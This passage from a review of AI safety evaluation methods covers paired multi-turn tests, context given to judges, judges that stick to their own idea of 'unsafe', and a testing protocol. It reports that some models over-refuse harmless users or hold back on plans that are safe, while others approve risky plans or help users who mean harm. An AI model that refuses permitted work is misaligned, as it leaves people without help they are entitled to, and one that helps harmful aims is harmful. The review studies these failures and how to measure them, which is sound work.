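| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 70.0 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 64.4 | 82.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 72.2 | 72.0% |

All four models clearly used the earlier fact, but they made different errors. GPT-6 Sol approved the risky plan about five times as often as Claude Opus 5.5 did. Claude Opus 5.5 held back more often after the user had removed the risk. Those replies were not necessarily all false alarms, because some may have asked a reasonable question first.

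The paper also reports how often a model that intervened in the risky version went ahead in the cleared one. For GPT-6 Sol, the rate was 82.6%. This rate is weaker evidence than the gap, because a model that ignored the history and went ahead at random 85% of the time would also go ahead in the cleared version after 85% of its interventions in the risky one.

Kimi-K3 had the largest gap despite scoring about 20 points below the leaders in the main test, possibly because the changed fact was always in a text message, whereas much of the evidence in the main test is in photographs. The researchers chose which 60 cases to use, so the results may not hold for all 195. The 60-case test didn't include the weakest models, which might ignore the history or not know the hazards.

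The fixed replies could have contained a hint, for example if the chatbot had already mentioned the height of the vehicle. In the half of the pairs where the earlier replies were neutral acknowledgments, the gaps were still 56.7 to 65.6 points.

Fixed histories also make the test less realistic. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which edits a model's own earlier replies, points out that different replies could have led users to write different messages. A counterfactual history isolates the effect of one fact but can't estimate how often real conversations go wrong.

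### Forgetting, not seeing or not knowing

A model may fail the cutting-board example because it didn't carry the chicken over from an earlier turn, didn't recognize it in the photograph, or never learned that it matters. *DailySafe* tested the first explanation by putting all the user's messages and images into a single request, in their original order. This should have helped if the models mainly had trouble carrying facts from turn to turn, but the average safety rate fell from 57.41% to 56.21%. Seven models improved and nine got worse, with Gemini 3.5 Flash gaining 6.5 points and MiMo-V2.6-Flash losing 10.8 points.

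Merging the turns also changes the task. The model writes one reply instead of three or four, so it has fewer chances to give bad advice but cannot warn the user early. These effects could hide a modest benefit from having all the facts together.

The images made a much larger difference. Removing them lowered the safety rate of all 16 models, by up to 41.4 points. Fourteen models scored higher with written descriptions than with the original photographs, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained 30.6 points. Many failures that look like forgetting therefore seem to come from not extracting the right information from a picture, and an evaluation that changes only the conversation history would miss that cause.

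The researchers also tried five existing safety methods on two small models. Four train the model further. The fifth, EchoSafe, leaves the model unchanged and gives it relevant notes from earlier cases.

| Method | Safety rate, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Safety rate, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| VLGuard | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| MIS | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| SafeGRPO | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Think-in-Safety | 7.9% | 7.7% |
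| EchoSafe | 7.9% | 13.0% |

The largest gain from training was five points, or about ten more conversations out of 195. Training with VLGuard, which uses safe and unsafe requests with images, reduced helpfulness to 0.3% on both models. It may have taught them to recognize bad requests, which is little use in a test where every user has a legitimate goal. But both models stayed below 10% even with written descriptions of the images, so they may have been too weak for this task. The same training might work better on a larger model.

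### Pairs that expose opposite failures

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, January 2026) contains pairs of three-turn conversations about 752 photographs. In each pair, one user has a harmless aim and the other means harm. Their messages differ only in the third turn in *escalation* pairs, and only in the first turn in *context-switch* pairs. For example, in a context-switch pair about a photograph of a cliff, one user first asks about safety precautions, while the other asks about the best place to push someone off. Both later ask which parts of the rock might give way.

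Only the context-switch pairs prove that a model has used the history, because the two chats in each escalation pair end with different messages. But in the context-switch pairs the user states the harmful aim openly, so a model could do well by reacting to one alarming message anywhere in the chat. It might also refuse the first request and then keep refusing because it has already refused once. The vehicle heights in *DailySafe* are a stricter test, since neither 2.26 m nor 2.00 m is alarming.

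GPT-5-mini judged the replies on a scale of 1 to 5, rating safety when the user meant harm and helpfulness when the user didn't.

| Model | Escalation, safety | Escalation, helpfulness | Context switch, safety | Context switch, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.45 | 3.55 | 2.85 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 2.78 |

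In the context-switch conversations, GPT-4.1 was too willing to help users who meant harm, and Claude Opus 4.5 was too cautious with users who didn't. Qwen3-VL-32B made both errors. It tended to miss danger that built up gradually, and it was much less helpful to harmless users in the context-switch conversations. These models are no longer current, but a single safety score would hide the same kinds of difference in newer ones.

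The researchers also had the models pick the user's aim from four descriptions. In the escalation conversations, LLaVA 1.6, a small open model, chose correctly for 81% of the harmless users and 25% of the harmful ones. Its average of 53% is barely better than the 50% it would get by always choosing the harmless aim.

Recognizing an aim doesn't guarantee a suitable response, either. GPT-4.1 identified 88% of the harmful aims in the context-switch conversations, yet its replies to those users scored only 2.85 for safety. The list of options may have helped it identify those aims by suggesting that the user could mean harm.

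Liu and colleagues tested five ways of making Qwen3-VL-8B safer, and none improved all of safety, helpfulness and recognition of the user's aim in both kinds of conversation. Adding defensive instructions to the prompt raised the safety score in context-switch conversations from 2.87 to 4.05, but the model's recognition of harmful aims fell from 76% to 54%. They attribute this to more conservative answers, but the replies to harmless users became slightly more helpful, which general caution doesn't easily explain.

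### Who gets the context?

A score can change because the model had more context or because the judge did. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) separated these effects by giving context to neither the model nor the judge, to the judge alone, or to both. It studied ordinary questions rather than safety. For example, the context for "Is coffee good for you?" might be a follow-up question about high blood pressure and the user's answer. Language models wrote the context for 1,881 questions. Judges then compared replies from two models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows how often each model won, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

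| Who saw the context | Human judges, GPT-4o | Human judges, Gemini | Model judges, GPT-4o | Model judges, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| The judge only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| The judge and the model | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

Both kinds of judge switched from Gemini to GPT-4o, but at different points. Model judges switched as soon as they could see the context, while human judges switched only when the models being compared also received it. A team that used only model judges would therefore have drawn a conclusion from the middle row that the human judges didn't support. Each human percentage rests on fewer than 100 comparisons, so a ten-point shift could be chance. But the human preference also reversed for one of the other two pairs of models when both the judges and the models being compared had the context.

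The three settings measure different things, as the message "How much would put him to sleep for good?" shows. If neither the model nor the judge sees the talk with the vet, the evaluation measures which reply looks better to someone who doesn't know who "him" is. If only the judge sees it, the evaluation measures whether the model's default reply happens to suit the dog's owner. A cautious default may suit the owner badly and still be a sensible reply to the bare message. Both must see the talk for the evaluation to measure whether the model can use it. Kempermann and colleagues used the judge-only setting in their first test of advice to vulnerable users.

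Judges also agreed more when they had context. Among people comparing GPT-4o and Gemini, agreement rose from 70.7% to 75.0% when only the judges saw the context. But judges with context also had to check first whether each reply met each of the user's requirements, so some of the increase may come from having a shared checklist.

### Judges that ignore what they receive

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges. In one experiment, the judges rated 194 prompts containing slang or events too recent for their training data. Adding an explanation of the unfamiliar term raised their average F1 by 0.06. Explanations taken from other prompts made no notable difference, so the improvement came from the content of the explanations and not just from the extra text.

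The judges were much worse at following a changed policy. Alloula and colleagues wrote two new definitions of "unsafe" that should have changed over 15% of the verdicts on a set of multilingual prompts, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the same rules used the labels "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe," the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. They seem to have been able to apply the new rules but to have reverted to their existing definition of safety when the labels used that word.

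An ordinary comparison with human labels wouldn't reveal this. Under the standard policy, the judges were about as accurate without a written definition as with one, because the policy resembled what they had already learned. A developer who adapts a guard or judge to an unusual service, such as a charity for drug users, needs to test it on cases that should be labeled differently under the service's policy than under a typical one.

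Context can also influence a judge too much. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that judges rated the same answer differently when they saw peer context, and that different judges' ratings moved in opposite directions. It suggests having a judge rate the answer first without the context, then with it, and reporting the change.

### What safety benchmarks usually measure

Most safety benchmarks can't test the use of conversation history. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 68% use isolated, single-turn exchanges. About 79% rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity. They caution that their hand counts show trends and aren't exact.

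Their main objection is that a benchmark score is several steps removed from harm. Researchers turn an idea like "safety" into a set of prompts, then turn the replies into a number, and each step loses something. Halving a score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users. They recommend stating which risks a test leaves out, reporting uncertainty, and weighting failures by how often people make each kind of request:

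expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. Sexual requests are over 100 times as common in WildChat, so by this formula about one in every 90,000 of all requests would get a reply with self-harm content, and one in 110 would get a reply with sexual content. (The published table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) These rates don't show which problem matters more, since a bad reply about self-harm may do far greater damage.

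Results from paired tests need the same adjustment, because half of the items are risky by design. Suppose 10,000 users make requests like those in the *DailySafe* pairs, and the risk is present for 100 of them. At the rates in the table, GPT-6 Sol would approve 17 risky plans and hold back from 1,485 safe ones. Claude Opus 5.5 would approve 3 risky plans and hold back from about 2,640 safe ones. A developer would have to decide whether preventing 14 more risky approvals justifies over 1,100 more hesitations. That depends on how serious the danger is, since a scraped roof matters much less than a poisoning.

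### A short test protocol

These designs can be combined into a test that a small team could run.

1. **Write paired conversations.** Each pair should end with the same message and differ in one earlier fact, with the same length, topic and earlier replies. People should label both versions, and the team should drop any pair for which their verdict stays the same. When the researchers behind *Useless but Safe?* reused CASE-Bench, they removed crimes against children and three other categories in which context hardly changed people's ratings.

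2. **Report both error rates.** The team should give the misses, the false alarms and the gap, along with the share of pairs in which both answers are right. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which rewrites the same task with harmless, ambiguous and malicious aims, found that average safety can hide inconsistent treatment of the versions. With 60 pairs, an error rate of 15% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

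3. **Run the test without the history.** A model that receives only the last message should have a gap of about zero. If it doesn't, something in the pairs is giving away the answer. For guard classifiers, the team should also score every message separately and keep the highest score, which shows how much a guard can achieve by finding one alarming message. An unrelated history of similar length can show whether extra text alone changes the verdicts.

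4. **Test the judge separately.** The judge should grade the same reply with and without the history, and the team should report how often its verdict changes. Its instructions should say which reply to grade. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the judge sees the conversation so far but scores only the chatbot's final message.

5. **Have people check the judge.** They should grade a random sample from both versions of the pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing averages isn't enough. Liu and colleagues checked 50 replies and found that GPT-4.1's average safety score was 2.77 from the judge and 2.81 from people, but two sets of scores can have the same average and disagree on every reply. Overall agreement can also look good merely because most replies are safe. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives a more useful breakdown. On 225 replies,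 its judge agreed with people 93.8% of the time about whether a reply was a refusal, but between 80.0% and 96.4% of the time on different aspects of whether the model understood the danger.

The human check should include many replies whose meaning depends on what the user implied. Yu and colleagues compared an LLM judge with an expert on 30 replies to simulated teenagers in distress, and the two agreed exactly on 77%. They disagreed mainly when the expert inferred something the wording didn't state.
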